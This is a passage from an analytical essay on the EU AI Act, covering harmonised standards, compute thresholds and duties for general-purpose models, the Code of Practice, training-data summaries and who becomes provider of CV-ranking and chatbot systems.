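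Standards are voluntary, and a provider can use other methods if it can justify them. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard does not help a company accused of bias. Codes of practice give no such presumption.

Article 42 grants some presumptions of conformity that do not depend on a standard. For example, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of its intended use is presumed to meet the requirement to take account of that setting. A tool for Portuguese shops that was trained and tested on Portuguese shop applications would benefit, but the applications could still be biased.

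The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, although it was worried about the delays. It preferred to consider guidance, which would help providers but would not shift the burden of proof.

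### One finished standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard to have completed the whole process so far. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that the standard "changes everything" and gives companies a clearer way to show conformity, especially with Article 17. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, expects "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". These are large claims for a standard about how a company organises its work. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025),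 explained "quality" as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and covered responsibilities, staff competence, suppliers, changes and incidents. Such a standard gives a company a sound way to check whether its ranking tool is fair, but the company must still carry out the check.

Under Article 40, systems that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The European Commission restated this in its 2025 request for standards, referring to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17, the main subject of EN 18286, is in Section 3, so Article 40, read literally, gives no presumption of conformity with it.

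The legislators apparently did not intend this. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a paragraph to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for the obligations in both sections, but they left the original sentence unchanged. A court would probably accept the presumption, since the Commission requested the standard and cited it for this purpose. Providers who pay for the standard to gain legal certainty still deserve a clearer text.

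### The unfinished standards

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, counted 35 JTC 21 documents in development in July 2026. The table below lists the main drafts for high-risk systems. The last column matches each draft to the Act by subject, because a draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

| Draft | Subject | Matching article |
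|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

The three parts of prEN 18229 share the title "AI trustworthiness framework". Judging by their titles, they cover record-keeping, informing users and human oversight. Separate drafts cover accuracy, bias and security. A company could therefore follow all three parts and truthfully advertise that it met the European trustworthiness framework while still selling a tool that ranks women unfairly.

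The ranking tool also lacks a European accuracy standard of its own, since prEN 18281 concerns images. The closest projects on the Luxembourg list, which cover language systems and the measurement of classification and recommendation, are international and were also unfinished. European bodies can adopt an international standard only if it fits the Act. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a way to meet Article 17, because it found the standard's concept of risk fundamentally different from the Act's.

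The risk-management standard may be ready shortly before the duties for recruitment tools begin. EN 18286, the quality-management standard, went out for consultation in October 2025, and the Commission cited it a year later. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation in May 2026. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in May 2027, about seven months before those duties begin. This forecast rests on only one example, and risk management may prove more contentious than quality management, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

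### Who makes the value judgements

The best-known criticism of the Act's design centres on that decision. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. The draft's requirements were so broad that applying them would require contested choices about rights. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament cannot veto their standards.

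Anyone writing a standard on bias would face the same choices as the software company in the invented test. They could prescribe the metric, which determines whether the original tool passes, and they could set a limit of 6 points or leave the limit to the provider. Statistical expertise helps people see what each option does, but it cannot settle how many suitable women a tool may overlook.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

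The European Commission answered that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of standards, so their central role is reasonable. It also pointed to a committee questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

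The questionnaire is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission has no official figures on who takes part, and the members' list gives no professional affiliations. "Independents" could include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want identified. The number of experts is also a poor guide to who has time to draft the text. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, the European Trade Union Confederation complained that only "professional" standardisers could afford to participate. The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and the unions do not have an expert for each one. The unions can submit a formal opinion, but the confederation said this right had "limited teeth". The EU gives the confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards.

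The Commission's better reply is that it reviews the standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it is willing to refuse a standard. Member states and Parliament can also object after a standard is cited, although the Commission decides whether to withdraw it.

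This review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act or leaves out a requirement. It is less useful for judging the choice between 6 points and 15, because the Act contains no figure for comparison. The Commission also accepts that it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets its legal objectives. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius are therefore right about the most important choices. Legislators could settle some of them in the Act, or the Commission could do so in common specifications, for which it would at least be publicly answerable.

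### Public access to standards

CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in their standards, and national bodies sell them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys, and went to court when it refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in their favour. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them.

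The ruling should help anyone who wants to read EN 18286, since the Commission has now cited that standard. The Commission thinks the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or participant lists, because these have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less sure. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and participant lists.

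The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration, but two days later Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission defends the secrecy partly by citing the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Those interests may justify charging for a finished document, but they are a poor reason to hide who wrote it. While the affiliations stay secret, nobody outside the committee can check whether large companies dominate it.

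## Duties on general-purpose AI models

The company that trained the language model inside the CV-ranking tool has separate duties under Articles 51 to 56 of the Act, but the model itself needs no conformity assessment or CE mark. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Classifying models by compute

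Because a general-purpose model has no single use, the Act classifies it by its capabilities. If the Act classified these models by their possible uses, almost every large language model would be high-risk. Capabilities are hard to measure, especially before training ends, so the Act uses training compute as a substitute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) used to train a model, and engineers can estimate it before training begins.

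In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²², which would have covered more models. The final threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

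The Act itself sets the second threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the Union market.

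Engineers estimate training compute, C, with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

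| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the second threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

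The formula is approximate. For large models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N should count only that fraction. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply. But the Act counts cumulative compute, which according to Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so a model slightly below the threshold after its main training run may cross it later.

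A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the second threshold or learning that a model will reach it. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model reached the threshold.

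The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

### Whether the threshold is out of date

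The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models available, so any fixed compute threshold will eventually be outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the following months. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

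France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That would fit the Act's definition, which compares models with the most advanced ones, since the leading models of 2023 have been surpassed. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers remains dangerous after a better model appears. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a higher threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models over time.

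It would be safer to keep 10²⁵ as the trigger for notification and let providers of weaker models argue for an exemption. The Commission would have to examine tens of notifications, which is a real burden, but few companies are involved. If it raises the threshold, it will need to use the neglected criteria in Annex XIII to identify efficient models below the new threshold.

### The duties of every provider

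Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four main duties (European Commission, *Article 53*). Two do not apply to open-source models, unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Main contents | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, training process, data, compute, energy use and evaluation results | Exempt |
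| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Intended tasks, acceptable use, integration, input and output formats, type and origin of training data | Exempt |
| Copyright policy | Article 53 names no recipient | How the provider complies with EU copyright law and respects opt-outs from text and data mining | Required |
| Summary of training content | The public | The sources of the training data, set out on the AI Office's template | Required |

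A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union, with the same open-source exemption.

The software company that makes the ranking tool depends on the information listed in Annex XII. It wants to know whether the language model reads a Romanian CV as accurately as a German one. Annex XII's minimum list does not include evaluation results, although Annex XI requires the model provider to prepare them for the authorities. The company could rely on the broader wording of Article 53, which requires information that gives it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the provider could reply that the same paragraph protects its trade secrets. Either way, the company still has to test the model on its own applications.

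To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and may not charge for the model. The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that openness makes models more transparent. Anyone can test a published model, which is more useful to the software company than a supplier's description. The justification is only partly convincing, however, because the parameters don't show how the provider selected its data or how much energy training consumed, and an exempt provider need not record either for the authorities.

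Companies that adapt a model rarely become model providers. On the Commission's reading, this happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the software company fine-tunes that model once on 50,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each, the same formula gives 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The company remains the provider of the ranking tool, with all the high-risk duties, but has no duties under Article 53. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes.

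### Extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

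No authority has to approve the model before its release. Open-source providers have the same four duties, but after publication they cannot recall downloaded copies or see how people use them, so for them the evaluation before release matters most.

The provider has to assess harms that may never have happened. The software company can estimate how many suitable women its tool overlooks by testing it on 2,000 applications. The provider has no comparable sample for estimating the risk that its model helps someone build a biological weapon, so it has to infer that risk from the model's performance on related tasks.

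### The Code of Practice and its documents

The Act does not specify how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a voluntary method. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all model providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models have systemic risk.

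Under the transparency chapter, a provider records the information from Annexes XI and XII in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies building on the model. It is the closest equivalent to the software company's Annex IV file.

The safety chapter requires two further documents. The Safety and Security Framework is the provider's general policy for identifying, assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Model Report applies that policy to a particular model. The law firm Jones Day (2025) explains that the provider must prepare the report before placing the model on the market and then keep it current. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists the risk analysis, the safeguards, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations among the report's contents.

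The Code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must address:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that this list barely touches on fundamental rights, after a dispute during drafting over whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers. Suppose a language model rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's, and thousands of employers use it through different recruitment tools. It could exclude more women than any single employer ever did, but none of the four specified risks covers this. The Code does mention fundamental rights in its broader description of systemic risk, so a provider could add discrimination to its own list, but a provider that wanted to avoid the work could argue that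 it is not required to.

### How a provider decides that a systemic risk is acceptable

The provider sets out its criteria for accepting risks in its Framework. Under the Code, it is to define measurable tiers of capability for each systemic risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, or use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must justify its choice and allow a safety margin. It may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable.

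In a hypothetical example for cyberattacks, a provider puts a model in tier 1 if it helps a skilled attacker work faster, and in tier 2 if it can break into a well-defended company network on its own. Under the Framework, the provider can release a tier 1 model with monitoring for misuse, but can release a tier 2 model only if the safeguards stop 99% of test attacks. Testers ask the new model to break into ten simulated networks, with the limit for tier 2 set at three successes. The model succeeds once, so the provider records it as tier 1 in the Model Report and releases it.

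Another provider could set the limit at one success, which would put the same model in tier 2. A third could keep the limit at three but accept safeguards that stop only 90% of attacks. All three could comply with the Code if they justified their figures. Article 9 gives the software company the same freedom over its 6-point gap, but a model provider's mistake could harm people who have never used the model or applied for a job through the tool.

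The AI Office can challenge a weak justification. In the safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", which rules out some bad choices. But as with medical devices, the state of the art depends largely on what the industry already does, so it gives little protection if all the leading companies accept too much risk.

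After releasing a model, signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on severity, according to Jones Day. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the harm, the chain of events, the root cause and the provider's response. These reports could show that a limit was too generous, but only after someone had been harmed.

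### Who is responsible inside the company

If the manager who wants to launch a model also decides whether it has passed its tests, the criteria in the Framework offer little protection. Commitment 8 of the Code deals with this problem by dividing responsibility within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how to interpret it. Under Measure 8.1, the provider must allocate four responsibilities:

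| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or similar body supervises how the company manages systemic risk. |
| Ownership | Executives manage the risks that their own teams create, for example in research or product development. |
| Support and monitoring | A senior person, such as a chief risk officer, helps the risk owners and checks their work. |
| Assurance | Auditors tell the supervising body whether the arrangements are adequate. |

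The provider must describe this allocation in its Framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, in which those people judge risks sensibly and even-handedly.

The report deals mainly with Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers the least clear of the three. It interprets the wording in light of related law and the measure's purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist and priorities for implementation. The AI Office can use the checklist to ask whether a company's chief risk officer has ever delayed a launch, which is harder for the company to show than that it has appointed one.

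### Who has signed the Code and what they gain

Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list in September 2026 was shorter, with 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to PPC Land.

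All of these companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign. Article 53(4) lets a provider rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, and Article 55(2), in the text on Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* page, does the same for systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories such as Anthropic can therefore rely on the Code, while providers outside it, such as Meta, have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

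Articles 53 and 55 reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* therefore overstates the Code's effect when it says that signatories who abide by it gain the presumption. The Code itself, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, so no model provider can obtain the presumption yet. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the Union, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect.

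The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### Compliance with the training-data duty

Publishing a summary of training content is the easiest duty for outsiders to check. Providers must post the summary on their websites and wherever they distribute the model, by the time the model goes on the market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI Office's template is mandatory, even for companies that have signed the Code. If training continues after release, the provider must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission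 Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a way to grade these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether it had given a contact. An evaluator scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important questions, and a second person checked the result. They calculated one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find it, understand it and act on it).

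In January 2026 they found summaries for only four models or model families, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to the template's question about the use of public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

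The number of summaries grew quickly as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by early August and thought 20 models still lacked one, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Both counts had roughly doubled, and summaries had gone from about 66% of the combined figure to 63%. This measure is rough because one summary can cover several models and the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary.

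The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small European developers received all six top grades for transparency. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab had found in August that no provider named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for the domains. Many providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a newspaper could not tell whether its articles were in the data. Others wrote that they "may use" a particular filter, without saying whether they did.

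Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to these results. Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER have all signed, but the lab lists models from each as missing a summary and has found none from any of the four. Meta has not signed, and its three graded summaries received the same C and D+ grades as most of Anthropic's. The Code's transparency commitment covers the documentation for authorities and customers, so signing may be a better guide to that documentation, but outsiders can't check because it is not public.

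A high grade does not prove that a summary is true or that it reveals much. The evaluators read the summary but cannot inspect the training data, so they would not notice if a provider left out an embarrassing source. The image-model company Bria AI scored 87% for transparency partly because it uses only licensed data, about which the template asks for little detail.

Broader measures of transparency do not predict compliance with this duty either. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The researchers changed some indicators and added new companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. IBM came first with 95 points, yet it is one of the four signatories without a known training summary. In 2023, Stanford researchers scored ten providers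 against Parliament's draft of the Act, and the best received 36 of 48 points. Legislators later rewrote the duties in that draft, so those scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Assessments of safety frameworks

Several AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before the Code required them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of these for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

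They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low medians alone could mean that SaferAI set an unrealistic standard. Its criteria come from a proposal that one of its own researchers helped write, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The last column is better evidence because it includes only practices that some AI company had already committed to in writing. A typical company could triple its score by adopting them.

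The results are weakest on how much risk to tolerate, a decision that the Code leaves to providers. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining this limit. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for risks not yet identified. Some measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

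Governance was also weak. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Commitment 8 should close these gaps, and the high combined score suggests that companies can close them without waiting for new research.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so the results could depend on the length of a company's document rather than the care it takes. Their results also predate the Commission's enforcement powers, and the companies may have improved their frameworks since. The AI Office can find out whether they have by comparing each Framework with the company's test results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the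 capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluations. Outside researchers will find it harder to repeat SaferAI's exercise on the new documents, because signatories send their full Frameworks to the AI Office and need only publish a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

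## Commercial products built on general-purpose models

A shop manager without a CV-ranking tool can paste forty CVs into ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and ask for the best five. Both products are general-purpose AI systems, built on language models and usable for many tasks. Annex III classifies software by the purpose its provider intends, so the manager's legal position depends on what OpenAI or Microsoft intends the chatbot to be used for.

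### What a chatbot is intended for

A provider sets its system's intended purpose through what it publishes about it. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose (draft guidelines, May 2026, paragraph 12). The system is then high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

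As Freshfields notes, providers have to describe the intended use across all their materials, so a bare exclusion in the terms of service is not enough. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing, says that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The firm interprets paragraph 12 as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks this "may set a high bar".

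A chatbot maker that excludes no uses would have to manage the risks of ranking CVs, marking exams, scoring borrowers and examining asylum applications, and test its product for each. No company could do all of that well, so a sensible maker will exclude most high-risk uses. If it excludes recruitment, it must also stop advertising to recruiters. A maker that wants their business can sell a separate recruitment edition and test that. Forcing this choice is the best feature of paragraph 12, because a company that earns money from recruiters should know how its product treats applicants.

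Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft is less convincing when a provider has never mentioned recruitment. The Act refers to the use the provider has "specified", and a provider has hardly specified a use it never mentioned. Paragraph 12 also treats foreseeability as a reason to include a use, although the draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. The two passages are compatible if foreseeability matters only after a provider has presented its product as suitable for almost anything. The Commission should say so in the final version.

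The Commission had still not issued the final guidelines in early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, the Commission had extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Paragraph 12 is therefore still a proposal, and chatbot makers can't yet be sure what their advertising commits them to.

### How a customer becomes the provider

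Under Article 25(1), a company that did not develop an AI system can still take on the provider's duties. This happens in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency might sell the software company's ranking tool under the agency's brand. The two companies can agree in their contract to divide the obligations differently.
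2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. A hospital might retrain the shop-floor tool to rank nurses.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer might turn a general chatbot into a screening tool.

The original company then stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the copies it sells to everyone else. It must cooperate closely with the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

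The hospital would learn from the test reports that the original tool marked applicants down for career breaks, which are probably common among nurses too. With technical access, it could run the tool on nursing applications before relying on it.

Under Article 25(2), the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly forbidden others to make its system high-risk. The exemption makes sense only in the third situation, because in the others the system is already high-risk. If a chatbot maker properly excludes use in recruitment, its product stays out of the high-risk tier and the maker owes no help to an employer that ignores the exclusion.

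It is reasonable not to require a company to support a use it has forbidden. But an employer that ignores the exclusion is unlikely to have the skill to discover the chatbot's weaknesses itself, and those weaknesses will harm its applicants. The legislators could have kept the duty to disclose known failure modes even for forbidden uses. A maker that already knows its chatbot favours the first CV in a list could publish this with almost no effort.

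### Three ways to rank the same CVs

The software company bought access to a model, built the ranking tool and sells it under its own name, so it is the tool's provider even without Article 25(1). The retailer is the deployer, and the model's developer has only the separate duties of a model provider.

The software company lacks information about the model, such as how accurately it reads CVs in each language. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier, which is supposed to fill this gap. A useful agreement would include test results by language, a fixed version of the model to test, and several weeks' notice before the supplier withdraws that version. But a small company has little power to insist on these terms. If a large supplier offers only its standard contract, the company may have to accept it or find another model.

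The requirement for a written agreement suits free models poorly. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components from it, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that downloads a free model therefore needs an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The model's licence might count as the agreement, but only if it covers the information and assistance the company needs.

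Suppose an employer uses an ordinary chatbot whose maker also trained the model inside it. If the maker presents the chatbot as fit for any task and excludes nothing, the Commission's draft treats it as high-risk. The maker is then the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is its deployer. If the maker has clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the chatbot is not high-risk until the employer uses it to screen applicants. The employer may then become the provider under the third situation in Article 25(1). That situation covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the two companies can't both be the provider on this basis.

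DLA Piper, by contrast, holds that the user of a multi-purpose system, not its maker, defines the intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use "intended by the provider", and with paragraph 12, which DLA Piper itself calls an important complication. Article 25 covers users because they can change the purpose, but the maker sets it first.

An employer that becomes the provider would need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before it entered any CVs, but it has almost none of the necessary information. It can't examine the training data, and it may not know which version of the model produced the ranking. It could enter the same forty CVs in a different order to see whether the top five change, which would be a sensible test but far less than a technical file requires. The Greek business federation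 SEV also warns, in a compliance guide for companies that use ChatGPT and Copilot, that a supplier's assurance is not enough, the news site Newpost reported in November 2026.

It is unclear whether typing a request into a chatbot "modifies" its intended purpose. The word suggests something more lasting, such as a company policy of screening every applicant with the chatbot. A manager who uses it only once is a harder case, although the effect on the 35 people who miss an interview is the same. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain the three situations in more detail. The guidelines should give this question priority, since many managers already have chatbots on their computers.

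If a vendor fine-tunes an existing language model on 50,000 CVs and past hiring decisions and sells the result to a retailer as "ShopHire", the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system because it sells a recruitment product under its own name. The retailer is the deployer, and the original developer usually remains the provider of the underlying model.

The original developer's test results describe the model before the vendor changed it. Fine-tuning on past decisions could teach the model to mark down applicants with career breaks, even if the original treated them neutrally, so the vendor has to test for this itself. The retailer knows even less than the vendor, because the product's new name may hide whose model it uses, and the retailer has no general right to see the technical documentation that would identify the model.

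| Product | Provider of the model | Provider of the system | Deployer | Main missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool built on purchased model access | Model developer | Software company | Retailer | The model's accuracy by language; warning of changes |
| Chatbot that excludes no high-risk uses | Chatbot maker | Chatbot maker | Employer | How well the chatbot ranks applicants for this job |
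| Chatbot that clearly excludes recruitment | Chatbot maker | Employer, if its use changes the purpose | Employer | Almost everything needed for the technical documentation |
| Fine-tuned and renamed model | Original developer | Vendor | Retailer | How fine-tuning changed the model; whose model it is |

### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Under the Commission's guide, the vendor would also become a model provider if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. If the vendor adjusts all of the model's parameters, as the original training did, it only has to compare the number of tokens. Its 50,000 CVs contain about 50 million tokens, which would exceed a third only if the original developer had used fewer than 150 million. Developers train large language models on far more than that, so the vendor can be confident that it is below the threshold even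 if the developer keeps the figure secret.

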